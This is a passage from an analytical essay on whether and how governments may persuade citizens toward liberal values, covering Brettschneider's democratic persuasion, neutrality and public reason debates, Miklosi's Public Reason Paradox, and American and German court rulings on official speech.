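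Philosophers still dispute whether, and why, it can be wrong to persuade people with reasons. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that it can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the other person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it interferes with people's inquiries for the sake of their own beliefs or knowledge. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the more traditional idea that trying to change people's minds with reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents.

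Tsai's account fits democratic persuasion imperfectly because it concerns reasons that bear on the listener's own good, while a mayor who criticises the Klan is mainly defending other people. The version about the listener's will would apply to most such criticism, since few Klansmen want to hear it. But Brettschneider denies that anyone has a right to be free from criticism, and public debate can hardly work if people hear only the criticism they want. Tsai's point about time and space to think still applies, though. Officials speak with an air of authority, have experts to help them and can put their message in schools, streets and museums. Fox worries that citizens may be unable to escape that message.

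Brettschneider responds to worries about the state's "massive power" by accepting state speech only as long as other voices can still be heard. This clearly rules out a state media monopoly that shuts out critics. It allows a government to give a speech to a much larger audience than its critics have, as long as they can reply.

Ober's proposal about television shows how vague the condition is between these extremes. If every station had to carry one address a year, other speakers would have the rest of the year to answer it. They could still answer an official message that every station had to carry each evening, but fewer people might notice their answers. Brettschneider does not say how much state speech is too much. The condition also does not address Tsai's concern, because a government might leave all its critics free to speak and be heard, yet surround people with so many messages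 that they had little chance to think.

### A memorial-day campaign

Suppose a government runs a month-long campaign before Martin Luther King Day. It releases a film with footage of police using dogs and fire hoses on civil rights marchers, set to mournful music. A minister gives a speech on why all citizens have equal rights. Posters on every bus show the national flag above the words "Equal. Always." An online cartoon portrays segregationists as drooling apes.

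Brettschneider's rule excludes the cartoon because it mocks people and denies their humanity. The film is acceptable if the footage is genuine and the government also explains why segregation was wrong. The minister's speech gives reasons that the posters lack, but Brettschneider does not specify how closely reasons must accompany rhetoric. The campaign would satisfy the drowning-out condition if opponents could still publish, march and buy advertisements. If the government bought all the advertising space in the country for the month, the campaign would come closer to violating that condition.

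Fox's limit requires a closer look at each part. The footage shows viewers what some officials did to preserve segregation, which many may know about only from a textbook. The music is acceptable where it directs attention to a marcher's testimony, but not where it plays over a waving flag to make viewers feel proud and connect that pride with the government's message. The posters probably fail because they offer nothing to think about. A much better poster would reproduce a question from one of the literacy tests that officials once used to stop black citizens from voting. Passengers could try to answer it and then ask why anyone had to do so in order to vote.

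Plato's complaint and Tsai's both suggest that the government should give people a chance to respond, but neither rule requires this. The government could show the film in libraries and schools, with time for discussion afterwards, and have the minister take questions from people who disagree.

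## Do neutrality and public reason forbid the state to persuade?

A government that argues honestly, threatens nobody and leaves people time to think can still be taking sides. Many liberals believe that the state should not take sides when citizens disagree about how to live. Philosophers use the word "neutrality" for several versions of this rule, and whether democratic persuasion breaks it depends on which version is meant.

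### Effects, aims and justifications

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy not help or harm any way of life more than others. Democratic persuasion breaches it, because a successful campaign against the Klan leaves the Klan with fewer members. But so does almost everything else a government does. A free public library benefits readers more than hunters, and a law protecting religious freedom makes it easier for young people to leave a strict sect. Few liberals demand neutrality of effect, so breaching it is a weak objection to democratic persuasion.

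Neutrality of aim forbids the state to act in order to promote one outlook over another. Democratic persuasion breaches this rule if the rule covers every outlook, since a mayor who criticises the Klan wants people to reject its beliefs. But persuasion need not breach the rule if it covers only outlooks that accept equal citizenship. A teacher who defends votes for women hopes to change the mind of a pupil who opposes them, but is not trying to convert Catholics to Methodism.

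Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons for a policy. A government breaches it by closing shops on Sundays because the Sabbath is holy, but not by closing them to give workers a common day off. Democratic persuasion meets this standard as long as the state's case rests on equal citizenship. An official who argued that religion is superstition would breach it.

*Defending Neutrality*, an online essay in Liberal Currents, rejects the focus on aims because states are collections of competing interest groups and have no single intention. It follows the philosopher Gerald Gaus in asking instead whether people with different outlooks can each justify a law from their own point of view. A ban on pork, for example, would be neutral between Jews and Muslims because both religions forbid eating it. The essay also defines neutrality as a limit on the state's coercive powers, so under that definition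 a speech cannot breach it.

The essay's main analogy supports a wider rule. It compares the state to a marriage therapist who keeps her opinions to herself to help a quarrelling couple stay together. If she sides with one spouse, the other feels ganged up on and the marriage suffers. Since she can do this damage without coercing anyone, official speech could presumably damage relations between citizens too. A defender of democratic persuasion could answer that no good therapist would stay neutral if one spouse thought the other had no right to speak. This is a fair answer where equal standing is at stake, but it does not justify the state in joining ordinary disagreements about politics or religion.

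### Is equal citizenship a sectarian value?

Brettschneider claims that democratic persuasion is neutral among reasonable comprehensive doctrines. On Billingham's account, this claim depends on the substance-based limit, because equal citizenship is a political ideal that Catholics, Muslims and atheists can all accept without changing their views on God or the good life. The state therefore treats these outlooks alike, even though it opposes the Klan's.

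The legal scholar Greene, in *State Speech and Political Liberalism*, doubts that the ideal is so widely acceptable. He separates the scope of a liberal theory from its grounds. Brettschneider mostly limits the scope of his theory to people's dealings with one another as citizens, as a political liberal should. But Greene thinks the theory's grounds include particular ideas of autonomy, equality and open-mindedness that some fundamentalist believers reject, as do some secular people with firm views on raising children. Greene shares these ideas and would promote them if he held office, but he denies that they follow from liberal democracy itself. He therefore classes Brettschneider's theory as a comprehensive liberalism.

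Brettschneider's best example is schooling. He criticises *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to keep their teenage children out of school, arguing that parents have no right to shield children from ideas fundamental to liberal democracy. He also wants schools to encourage pupils to reflect and debate, and admits that this is not neutral. Greene contrasts him with Rawls, who thought the state should ask much less of sects that reject modern culture than Kant or Mill would have. Rawls thought these sects' children should know their rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime, and should be able to support themselves as adults.

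The contrast is smaller than Greene suggests. In the passage he quotes, Rawls adds that schools should encourage the political virtues, so that children want to honour fair terms of cooperation. This shapes what children care about as well as what they know, so Rawls's political liberalism includes some persuasion. Greene's objection is stronger on open-mindedness. A parent can believe that everyone has equal rights and also that children should learn obedience before they learn to question. A school can teach pupils why heretics are allowed to vote without taking sides between reasonable doctrines, but it would be taking sides if it taught that critical reflection is the best way to live.

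### Can liberals take their own side?

Alexander (2013), in *Free Speech and 'Democratic Persuasion'*, locates the problem in liberalism itself. He points out that liberals are committed to freedom of speech, religion and association, but some people use these freedoms to demand an end to them. The state must either outlaw such demands and no longer look liberal, or permit them and invite Robert Frost's joke that a liberal is too broad-minded to take his own side in a quarrel. Alexander traces this paradox to an ideal of "evaluative neutrality", which he thinks defines the liberal freedoms but is impossible for any state to achieve.

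Brettschneider tries to escape the paradox by having the state permit illiberal speech but argue against it. Alexander thinks this is just one side of the paradox, because a liberal state that campaigns against some of its citizens' opinions treats those citizens illiberally.

Protecting a view while arguing against it is contradictory only if liberal freedoms require the state to have no opinion about the views it protects. A doctor can respect a patient's right to refuse an operation while telling the patient that refusing is a mistake, because the right does not depend on the doctor being undecided. Some defences of free speech come close to requiring indecision. The legal scholar Martin Redish bases viewpoint neutrality on "epistemic humility", or doubt about our ability to know which opinions are correct. It would be odd for a state to protect the Klan on that basis and then confidently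 declare it wrong. But Brettschneider offers his theory as an alternative to Redish's, and bases viewpoint neutrality on autonomy and equal respect. A state that protects speech for the sake of these values can affirm them without contradicting itself.

Alexander also has a more practical worry, which this reply does not answer. He finds thin versions of liberalism philosophically unsatisfying, so he expects officials to keep replacing them with thicker ones. Suppose a government of "luck egalitarians", who believe that justice requires compensating people for bad luck, decides that equal citizenship means providing this compensation. It would then regard libertarians as illiberal, denounce them and cut off their subsidies. After losing an election, the luck egalitarians would get the same treatment from their successors. Alexander notes that Brettschneider accepts libertarianism as compatible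 with equal citizenship, so Brettschneider's theory forbids treating libertarians this way. But Alexander doubts that officials would obey that part of the theory. His evidence comes mainly from American colleges, some of which he accuses of treating opposition to affirmative action as racism. This evidence is suggestive, but it is not systematic, and colleges are not governments.

### Does public reason apply to speech?

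Public reason may forbid the state to argue for any value that some reasonable citizens reject. Whether it does depends on why political power needs a public justification.

Many philosophers hold that power needs justifying because it is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes Charles Larmore's argument that when we force people to obey a rule for reasons they could not accept, we use them as mere means and ignore their capacity to reason. An official who argues with people appeals to that capacity, so on this account mere speech needs no public justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes Rawls's remark that "political power is always coercive power" and lists Jonathan Quong among those who apply the requirement of public justification to coercive laws.

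Greene is similarly permissive. He thinks neutrality should limit what the state regulates, not what it says. In his view, a government may announce that it prefers childbirth to abortion, or support either side on affirmative action. It must identify itself as the speaker, coerce nobody, avoid monopolising the debate, and not rest its case mainly on expressly religious arguments. Federal, state and local governments will often disagree, so citizens will hear several official views and can make up their own minds. Brettschneider, by contrast, would keep the state out of the disputes over abortion and affirmative action.

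Other philosophers, including Bird (2014) in *Coercion and public justification*, deny that only coercion needs justifying. Bird argues that because democratic citizens make their laws together, they owe one another a justification even for some laws that force nobody to do anything. The encyclopedia's example is a law that sets the words of a national pledge of allegiance but lets people choose whether to swear it. If the pledge described the country as a Christian nation, Jewish citizens could reasonably object even though they never had to say it.

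Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt extend the requirement of public justification to moral demands, because someone who tells others what they must do claims authority over them. A mayor who says that people must stop shunning their Muslim neighbours makes such a demand without threatening anyone. In *The Morality of State Symbolic Power* (2016), Tsai argues that even monuments and street names need special justification when the state uses them to strengthen people's commitment to liberal ideals, because this may conflict with respect for their autonomy.

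Defenders of the coercion account can respond by widening the meaning of "coercion". *Public Reason and Structural Coercion* (2020) defines it as the exercise of collective political power that shapes society's basic structure, meaning its main institutions. Policies that seem non-coercive then count as coercive. This would be a serious problem for Brettschneider. If a national curriculum helps to shape the basic structure, teaching is coercive on this definition, and he could no longer use coercion to explain the difference between a lesson and a ban.

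In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls asked judges, officials and candidates for office to respect public reason when they discuss fundamental political questions, but he did not apply it to arguments within churches, universities and other private associations. He was concerned with how officials defend the use of power, so he did not directly settle what they may say when they only want to change people's values.

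The wider view of public reason is more convincing. A government might put up posters declaring Christianity the one true faith, with no penalty for anyone who disagrees. Someone who thinks that only coercion needs justifying could object to the taxes that paid for the posters. But the posters would be just as objectionable if a donor had paid for them, because the government would still be telling non-Christians, in the name of the whole country, that their religion was false.

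Yet the wider view does not forbid democratic persuasion. Rawls counts only the objections of reasonable citizens, who accept one another as free and equal, so a Klansman's objection does not count against the speech. The outcome is less certain in Gaus's theory, which also counts the objections of many people who are not liberals, provided that their beliefs could survive a respectable amount of reasoning from their own starting points. A member of a patriarchal sect might qualify, and might have grounds to reject official speeches about the equality of the sexes.

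### The Public Reason Paradox

So far the state has been arguing with people who reject equal citizenship. In *Can a Liberal State Promote Social Cohesion?*, Miklosi (2024) asks whether the state may also try to change the minds of reasonable citizens. He starts from Nils Holtug's book *The Politics of Social Cohesion*, which discusses a difficulty for people who want both a generous welfare state and open immigration. Much research suggests that generous welfare policies depend on widespread trust and solidarity, and some of it suggests that these depend on cultural similarity.

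Holtug considers the evidence about cultural similarity inconclusive. He finds that trust and solidarity also tend to be higher where institutions are impartial, incomes are more equal and people share liberal values, though the direction of cause and effect is not always clear. A government might therefore keep both open immigration and a generous welfare state by promoting liberal values. Miklosi accepts these findings and asks whether public reason would allow it. His Public Reason Paradox has four premises and two conclusions:

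1. The state must treat its citizens with equal concern and respect.
2. Well-functioning liberal institutions are not enough to create the social conditions that policies of equal concern and respect need.
3. Those institutions would create stable support if the state also spoke in favour of liberal values.
4. Some reasonable citizens reasonably believe that they have adequate reasons to reject such speech.
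5. From premise 4, it follows that the speech violates public reason and is impermissible.
6. The state is therefore not allowed to do something that it must do to fulfil its duty.

Premise 1 leads to a demand for welfare policy because Miklosi, like Holtug, thinks justice requires egalitarian distribution. Premise 2 is compatible with Rawls's hope that people who live under fair institutions will come to value them, since it is only the claim that this may not happen often enough to keep the policies secure. Premise 3 combines Holtug's findings about shared values with the assumption that official speech can spread those values.

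Premise 4 is the least obvious, since it is unclear why a reasonable person would object to mere speech. Miklosi argues that public reason makes the state's legitimacy depend on what a range of reasonable citizens can accept, given the views they have formed in a free society. Suppose a third of reasonable citizens have good grounds, given their own views, for rejecting a redistributive tax, so the tax fails the test. The government then promotes equality for ten years, until nearly all of them change their minds. The tax now passes, but only because the government has changed the opinions that should have restrained it. Miklosi says that this may look like "cheating". It also makes public reason less attractive to citizens who are reasonable but not liberal, because a state that could convert them would not need to accommodate them.

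The argument has a gap because premise 3 is that official speech would be enough, together with good institutions, while the final conclusion depends on official speech being necessary. Political parties, trade unions and newspapers can also argue for equality, and public reason does not restrain them in the same way. Miklosi allows that support might come without official speech, through luck or better institutions, but he thinks egalitarians would be unwise to depend on this.

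Some versions of public reason avoid the paradox. In Quong's version, liberal principles must be justified to idealised citizens rather than actual ones, so a government cannot gain legitimacy by changing people's opinions. Miklosi objects that this abandons the point of public reason, which was to respect the disagreements people actually have.

Another response is to apply public reason only to constitutional essentials, such as voting rules and basic liberties, so that a legislature could adopt a welfare policy that some reasonable citizens reject. But Rawls also applied public reason to matters of basic justice, including the principles for distributing income and wealth, so his followers cannot safely rely on this response. And if Gaus and Kevin Vallier are right to apply the requirement much more widely, the state may not be able to adopt egalitarian policies legitimately, whether or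 not it campaigns for them.

### Why thick values cause the trouble

The paradox does not arise if "liberal values" means only the thin idea that all citizens are free and equal. Every reasonable citizen accepts that idea by definition, so premise 4 is false. The state also cannot change the range of reasonable opinion in its own favor by promoting the idea, because the views it argues against, such as a Klansman's rejection of equality, were never in that range.

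A thick ideal also includes demanding views about how to share income and wealth, and reasonable people disagree about these. Someone who wants low taxes and a small welfare state can accept that the poor have the same rights and standing as the rich. Some liberals have hoped that reasonable people would disagree about religion and the good life but not about justice. Lister (2011) notes that many people find this implausible, and quotes Michael Sandel's argument that disagreement about justice is just as deep. Holtug clearly has thick values in mind, since the values he links to trust include opposition to hierarchy and a desire for things to improve for "those who have less".

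Miklosi distinguishes his problem from Brettschneider's because the people Brettschneider wants the state to persuade deny that some people are equals. But this distinction holds only while democratic persuasion appeals to a thin ideal, and Brettschneider's verdict against the Christian Legal Society seems to require a thicker one. If the society's members are reasonable citizens with an unpopular view of marriage, a law school that presses them to change that view also faces Miklosi's paradox.

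### How Miklosi lets the state persuade

Miklosi rejects the paradox's first conclusion. He argues that the state need not treat citizens' present opinions as fixed, and may try to persuade people before it asks what they can accept. Rational persuasion is a respectful way to treat someone who can reason. Some citizens have also never met a good case for certain reasonable views, through no fault of their own. Hearing one makes their opinions better considered, whether or not they change their minds. The state also has more reason to take an objection seriously if people still hold it after hearing a good argument.

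By this reasoning, if people benefit from hearing views they have missed, the state has reason to expose them to all of those views and not just its own. Egalitarians may not like this consequence. Miklosi gives the example of academics who rarely meet anyone who is not progressive. On this argument, they would be candidates for official persuasion toward less progressive views.

He then places three constraints on the state when it promotes values that reasonable people dispute:

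- It should use persuasion, not advocacy. Persuasion consists mostly of rational argument, with historical examples whose relevance is fairly uncontroversial. Advocacy means the methods of an election campaign, especially emotional words and images that create good or bad associations.
- It should argue for its own view and, as far as possible, avoid arguing against rival ones. Miklosi makes an exception for marginal views that treat some social groups as inferior.
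- If it has to criticise a rival view, it should discuss the idea and not name the people or organisations who hold it.

These constraints are much tighter than those of Brettschneider, who lets officials use emotion and wants them to denounce the Klan by name. The difference makes sense because the two accounts have different targets. Advocates of a small welfare state have done nothing to deserve official denunciation, and they pay for the campaign like everyone else.

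### A campaign for child benefit

Suppose a government pays every family the same monthly sum for each child and funds this by taxing high incomes more heavily. Support for the policy is falling, so the government decides to promote the value behind it, that society should give priority to the people who have least.

The government can begin by stating its reasons in the law itself and in a leaflet to every household. Miklosi thinks any state must do this for the laws it makes. He does not object to the government mentioning equality, because this explains a decision it has already made.

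Next the government commissions a television advertisement in which a small boy walks to school through the snow in worn-out shoes. Sad piano music plays until the words "A decent country shares" appear. This is advocacy, and opponents have no public money for a film about a shopkeeper struggling with her tax bill. The government is also speaking in their name. Miklosi also worries that viewers may not know whether the argument or the music moved them. But he accepts that moral argument is often emotional in tone, and that this can help people appreciate the reasons. So an interview with a mother about what she spends the money on might be acceptable, even though the advertisement is not.

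A booklet would be better. In it, the government could point out that children do not choose their parents, and ask readers what support they would want for poor families if they did not know which family they would be born into. Miklosi would require the government to give people with other views an adequate platform, perhaps by printing their reply in the same booklet.

The constraint on negative argument is harder to follow. A chapter called "Why low taxes are unjust" would breach it, because readers who favour low taxes could in good faith take it as an attack on them. But the booklet can hardly explain why rich families get the payment too without saying what is wrong with paying only the poor. Miklosi admits that arguments for a policy are often comparative. When they are, the booklet should discuss the alternative policy without mentioning the party and the taxpayers' association that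 support it. The prime minister may still attack both at an election rally, because Miklosi distinguishes elected politicians and candidates from officials who speak for the state.

### Does his answer work?

Miklosi gives a good answer to the charge of cheating. The ten-year campaign for the redistributive tax was troubling because the government could produce whatever agreement it needed. If citizens have heard strong arguments on both sides, their agreement is better evidence that the tax is acceptable than their earlier opinions were. But this depends mainly on opponents having a fair chance to reply, which Miklosi mentions only as a condition of proper persuasion. A booklet that met all three constraints but gave opponents no space could still mislead readers by omission.

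He does not say when persuasion has to end. The state must respect objections that remain after it has tried every permissible means of persuasion, but a government can always claim that it has not yet explained itself well enough. If the child benefit continues in the meantime, its opponents pay for a policy they may have good reason to reject, and there is no date by which the state must respect their objections. A fixed limit, such as one campaign followed by a vote, would help.

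The constraint against negative argument also rests on a slight difference, between defending a view and criticizing its rivals. Miklosi calls his reason for the constraint "hardly self-evident". A committed libertarian who reads in the booklet that a just society gives priority to the poor will understand that the government thinks libertarians are wrong. Leaving out the direct criticism is more polite and probably reduces resentment, but it doesn't make the booklet neutral.

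More seriously, the constraints weaken premise 3, the paradox's assumption that official speech would secure enough support for egalitarian policies. Official speech will probably persuade fewer people if it avoids emotional appeals and criticism of rivals and gives opponents space to reply. Miklosi himself doubts that such speech would make a huge difference where citizens disagree deeply. He shows that the state may argue for thick values, but a government that follows his rules may still fail to win the support it needs.

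Greene would let the state do much more. One American state could campaign for generous child benefits while its neighbour campaigned for lower taxes, and citizens could compare the two. This would protect dissenters reasonably well in a federation with strong local governments, but less well in a centralised country, where a single majority controls most official speech until the next election.

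Miklosi adds two reasons for caution. The body that argues for child benefit also collects taxes and enforces the law, so citizens may find it hard to treat its arguments as mere contributions to a debate. And even people who share a thick ideal of equality disagree about which policies it supports, so the government may be wrong about its own values. He concludes that the state should prefer methods that do not promote disputed values, though persuasion may sometimes be necessary. For child benefit, that means paying families on time and treating every applicant alike, since Holtug found that people show more trust and solidarity where they see institutions working well and impartially.

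## What do courts let governments say?

American courts place few limits on what a government says in its own voice, but they stop it from favouring some private speakers over others. German courts require ministers to stay neutral between political parties, though they also hold that the state must defend the constitution against parties that attack it.

### The government speech doctrine

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Under the government speech doctrine, the U.S. Supreme Court reads the amendment as protecting private speakers, not as requiring a government to be neutral in its own speech. Without this doctrine, a health department could hardly warn people about smoking unless it also published the case for cigarettes. If citizens dislike an official message, their main remedy is to vote for someone else.

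Most disputes are therefore about who is speaking. Five cases show how the Court has decided:

- *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991): Federal rules barred family planning clinics that took certain federal grants from advising patients about abortion. The Court upheld the rules because a government that pays for a programme may decide what the programme includes.
- *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995): A public university paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. The Court held that the university had opened a forum for private speech and could not exclude a viewpoint from it.
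- *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009): A city in Utah displayed a donated Ten Commandments monument in a park but refused one from Summum, a small religious group. The Court held that permanent monuments in a public park are the city's own speech, so the city could choose among them.
- *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015): Texas rejected a design for a car licence plate that showed the Confederate battle flag. By five votes to four, the Court held that specialty plates are the state's speech, even though drivers choose and pay for them.
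- *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022): Boston let private groups raise flags outside City Hall but refused a Christian flag. The Court held that the flags were private speech because the city had approved about fifty different ones with almost no control over their messages.

In *Shurtleff* the Court considered the history of the kind of expression at issue, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government had shaped the message. Judges can disagree on these questions. The four dissenters in *Walker* doubted that anyone would think a Texas license plate with the words "Rather Be Golfing", or one for an out-of-state university, expressed the state's opinion.

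A government can also speak through advertising that private businesses pay for. Greene (2013), in *Government Endorsement*, discusses a 2005 case in which beef producers objected to a compulsory charge that funded beef advertisements. The producers lost because the advertisements were the federal government's speech. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the government should at least have to identify itself as the speaker. Disclosure matters for democratic persuasion because voters cannot hold a government responsible for a message they do not know it sent.

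### Who speaks, but not what they say

Under this doctrine, officials may do nearly everything Brettschneider asks of them. A president can condemn the Ku Klux Klan, and a city can put up a statue of Martin Luther King without giving the Klan space for a monument beside it. But the doctrine equally protects governments that promote the opposite message. The ruling that allowed Texas to refuse a license plate with the Confederate flag would also have allowed it to issue one, and the state already had an official Confederate Heroes Day.

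Brettschneider makes this criticism by comparing *Rust* and *Rosenberger*. He doubts that the two cases differ in the way the Court supposed. The doctors in *Rust* probably did not think they were delivering the government's message, any more than the students in *Rosenberger* thought they were speaking for their university. He argues that the real issue in both cases was whether the state could use its money to favour some viewpoints over others.

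He does not dispute the result in *Rosenberger*, but he rejects the rule behind it. If every public forum had to be neutral between viewpoints, a university that funded student groups could not refuse money to his hypothetical group that opposes admitting women and racial minorities. In *Rust*, he accepts that the state did not have to be neutral but objects to the message it chose. The rules kept patients from learning about a legal right, which implied that they could not be trusted to decide what to do with it. The Court missed this fault because it did not ask whether the message was compatible with equal citizenship after finding that the government could set it.

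Part of his argument about *Rust* is out of date. In 2022 the Court ruled that the U.S. Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, so a clinic in a state that bans abortion could no longer be accused of hiding that right. But his general criticism does not depend on abortion. A test that only identifies the speaker cannot distinguish a lesson on why segregation was wrong from a lesson in its favour.

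Courts could come to treat even a public library's choice of books as government speech. Officials in Llano County, Texas, removed seventeen library books, including a young readers' history of the Ku Klux Klan and Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, which is about racial hierarchy. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Little v. Llano County* that library users could not challenge the removals as a violation of free speech. Some judges in the majority also considered a library's choice of books to be government speech. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

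Greene gives the best reply to Brettschneider's criticism when he argues that other parts of the constitution limit official speech. He agrees with the legal scholar Nelson Tebbe that racist speech by the state could violate the Equal Protection Clause. The ban on an official religion limits what the state can say about God. Greene also thinks that a governing party cannot use the state to urge voters to keep it in office.

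So American law as a whole does not treat official speech for and against equality in the same way. But people whom official speech demeans may be unable to get a court to hear their claim. Carlos Moore, a black lawyer in Mississippi, sued over the Confederate emblem in the state flag. In *Moore v. Bryant* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed his case without deciding whether the flag violated equal protection. The court held that he could not sue just because an official message made him feel stigmatised. He had to show that the state had treated him unequally in some other way. Mississippi replaced the flag three years later because its legislature chose to. Greene's reply is therefore more convincing as a reading of the constitution than as a description of what someone insulted by the government can expect from a judge.

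### When officials lean on someone else

A government can also silence a speaker indirectly, by pressuring a business the speaker needs. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of doing this after a school shooting in Florida. According to the group, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to such groups, and several companies cut theirs.

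All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group harshly and urge others to shun it, but may not use the power to punish in order to suppress the group's speech. To tell the two apart, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. The same request can therefore be coercive from a regulator but not from a mayor with no authority over insurance.

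Despite the group's victory, a lower appeals court dismissed its claim against Vullo personally in 2025. The court found that earlier cases had not made it clear enough that this kind of pressure was unlawful when aimed at a company's insurance business rather than its speech.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a company to restrict their posts or was likely to do so again. It did not decide whether the officials had crossed the line between persuasion and coercion.

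Legal scholars disagree about whether coercion is the right test. Philip Hamburger points out that the First Amendment forbids "prohibiting" the free exercise of religion but only "abridging" the freedom of speech. He argues that to abridge means to reduce, so officials can violate the amendment even when a platform cooperates willingly. Somin, in *Abridgement, Coercion, and Freedom of Speech*, replies that nobody loses any freedom unless someone is compelled. He writes that if an official persuaded *Reason* magazine to stop publishing his blog posts, the magazine would be exercising its own freedom.

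Somin is probably right about the magazine, but the request in his example is far from democratic persuasion. The official would not have tried to change Somin's mind or answered his arguments for readers, and they would have heard less from Somin. A mayor who explains to the town why the Klan is wrong comes much closer to what Brettschneider has in mind than one who asks a hotel to cancel a Klan meeting, though that request may break no law.

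### Germany's duty of neutrality

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees political parties an equal chance to compete. The country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2014), infers from this that ministers may not use their office to help or harm a party. It held that ministers may join political arguments but must be neutral whenever they draw on the authority or resources of their office. A minister may therefore attack a party when speaking as a politician at a party conference, but not on the ministry's website, which is a resource the opposition does not have.

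Three of the court's main rulings concern the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013. In 2015 the AfD announced a demonstration against Chancellor Angela Merkel's refugee policy under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". Johanna Wanka, the education minister, replied in a press release on her ministry's website that the AfD deserved the red card instead. The party argued that this was an official call for a boycott, and it won (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2018). According to Hufen's (2026) survey of German cases, *Rechtsprechung und Literatur zum Thema „Neutralitätsgebot“ bzw. Chancengleichheit der Parteien*, the ruling lets ministers answer criticism factually but does not let them respond to attacks on the government with abuse. The duty of neutrality also applies outside election campaigns.

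In 2018 Horst Seehofer, the interior minister, told an interviewer that the AfD was corroding the state. The court ruled in 2020 that he had violated the party's rights by publishing the interview on his ministry's website, but not by giving it.

The case about Merkel divided the judges. In February 2020 the parliament of Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany, elected Thomas Kemmerich of the FDP, a small liberal party, as head of government by 45 votes to 44. He had apparently won with votes from both the AfD and Merkel's party, the centre-right CDU. At a press conference in South Africa with the country's president, Merkel called the election "unforgivable" and "a bad day for democracy" and demanded that the result be undone. Her government published the transcript on its websites.

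The court ruled by five votes to three that both Merkel's remarks and their publication violated the AfD's rights. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022) explains that she was speaking as chancellor, since she stood before the national flag on a state visit and never made clear that she was speaking for her party. Her government argued that she had to speak to hold the governing coalition together and protect Germany's reputation abroad. The judges accepted that such reasons could justify taking sides but saw no evidence that the coalition or Germany's reputation was at risk.

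Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented, arguing that citizens know a chancellor is also a party politician and do not expect her to be neutral in political debate. In her view, they expect neutrality when the government does administrative work, such as informing people about health risks or welfare benefits. Verfassungsblog's *Das Merkel-Urteil verpasst die Chance, den Willen zur Verfassung zu stärken* (2022) likewise criticises the majority for stretching the duty of neutrality too far. The dissent is convincing about the press conference, since hardly any viewer would have judged Merkel's words differently if she had begun with "speaking as a member of the CDU". It is less convincing about the websites, which public money paid for and which the AfD could not use to reply.

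Germany's duty of party neutrality has limits. The federal president, who represents the whole country and does not compete for power, could lawfully call far-right activists "crackpots". In September 2025, Hamburg's constitutional court rejected an AfD complaint about a minister's speech in parliament (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, *Keine Pflicht zur Neutralität während der parlamentarischen Debatte*, 2025). The duty also leaves a ministry free to campaign against racism without naming a party. When officials criticise groups that are not parties, German courts ask instead whether the officials argued objectively. In a 2017 case about an anti-Islam march in Düsseldorf, the Federal Administrative Court held that a mayor had to stay within reasoned debate and could not try to steer residents' political behaviour.

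### A constitution that takes sides

German law is not neutral about democracy itself. The Basic Law, adopted after the Nazi period, gives the Federal Constitutional Court the power to ban parties that seek to destroy the "free democratic basic order", which includes human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Merkel judgment confirms that the government must defend these principles and may publicly call a party anti-constitutional. The government's assessment of a party is unlawful only if it is so hard to understand that it must be arbitrary.

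Merkel could not rely on this because she had not said that the AfD threatened the constitution or explained why a majority that depended on its votes was bad for democracy. The ruling gives officials a reason to explain themselves, as Brettschneider also asks them to do, though it may at first seem odd that a more serious accusation might have been lawful.

A state court has since applied the rule to an official who did explain herself. In January 2024 Malu Dreyer, head of government in Rhineland-Palatinate, wrote on her official Instagram account that the AfD and other enemies of the constitution were using the word "remigration" to disguise a plan to deport millions of people for racist reasons. The Verfassungsgerichtshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *VGH O 11/24* (2025) rejected the AfD's complaint in three steps:

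1. Dreyer spoke in her official role and judged a party negatively, so she did not respect the duty of neutrality.
2. Protecting the free democratic basic order can justify this, and her claims had enough basis in fact. The judges cited reports by the domestic intelligence services, decisions of other courts, and speeches in which AfD members of the federal parliament called for "remigration" by the million.
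3. Her language was pointed but still objective. She named specific dangers, did not defame anyone and did not recommend another party.

The AfD took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed the complaint in June 2025 because the party had not adequately explained how the remarks violated its rights. The federal judges therefore did not endorse the state court's reasoning. According to Hufen, one commentator fears that this reasoning gives governments a general power to get around the rule that only the Federal Constitutional Court can act against a party for being unconstitutional. Another approves of the result but thinks the judges should have examined whether it was proportionate to call the party an enemy of the constitution.

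The commentators have reason to worry, because the judges asked only whether Dreyer's view was understandable, not whether it was correct. The judges also relied partly on intelligence reports, which come from agencies that answer to governments. Courts check these agencies, with mixed results. According to MIP, a German journal on political parties, an administrative court in Cologne ruled in February 2026 that the federal agency may not, for now, classify the AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation. In June, Bavaria's highest administrative court announced in a press release that the Bavarian agency may keep observing the party (BayVGH, *AfD darf vom Bayerischen Verfassungsschutz beobachtet werden*, 2026). A minister can still point to evidence against the AfD, but should be careful not to claim that the federal agency's strongest classification is in force.

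### The same post in two countries

Suppose a regional leader writes on an official account that the fictional Homeland Party wants to take citizenship away from Muslims, that this is racist and unconstitutional, and that nobody should vote for the party.

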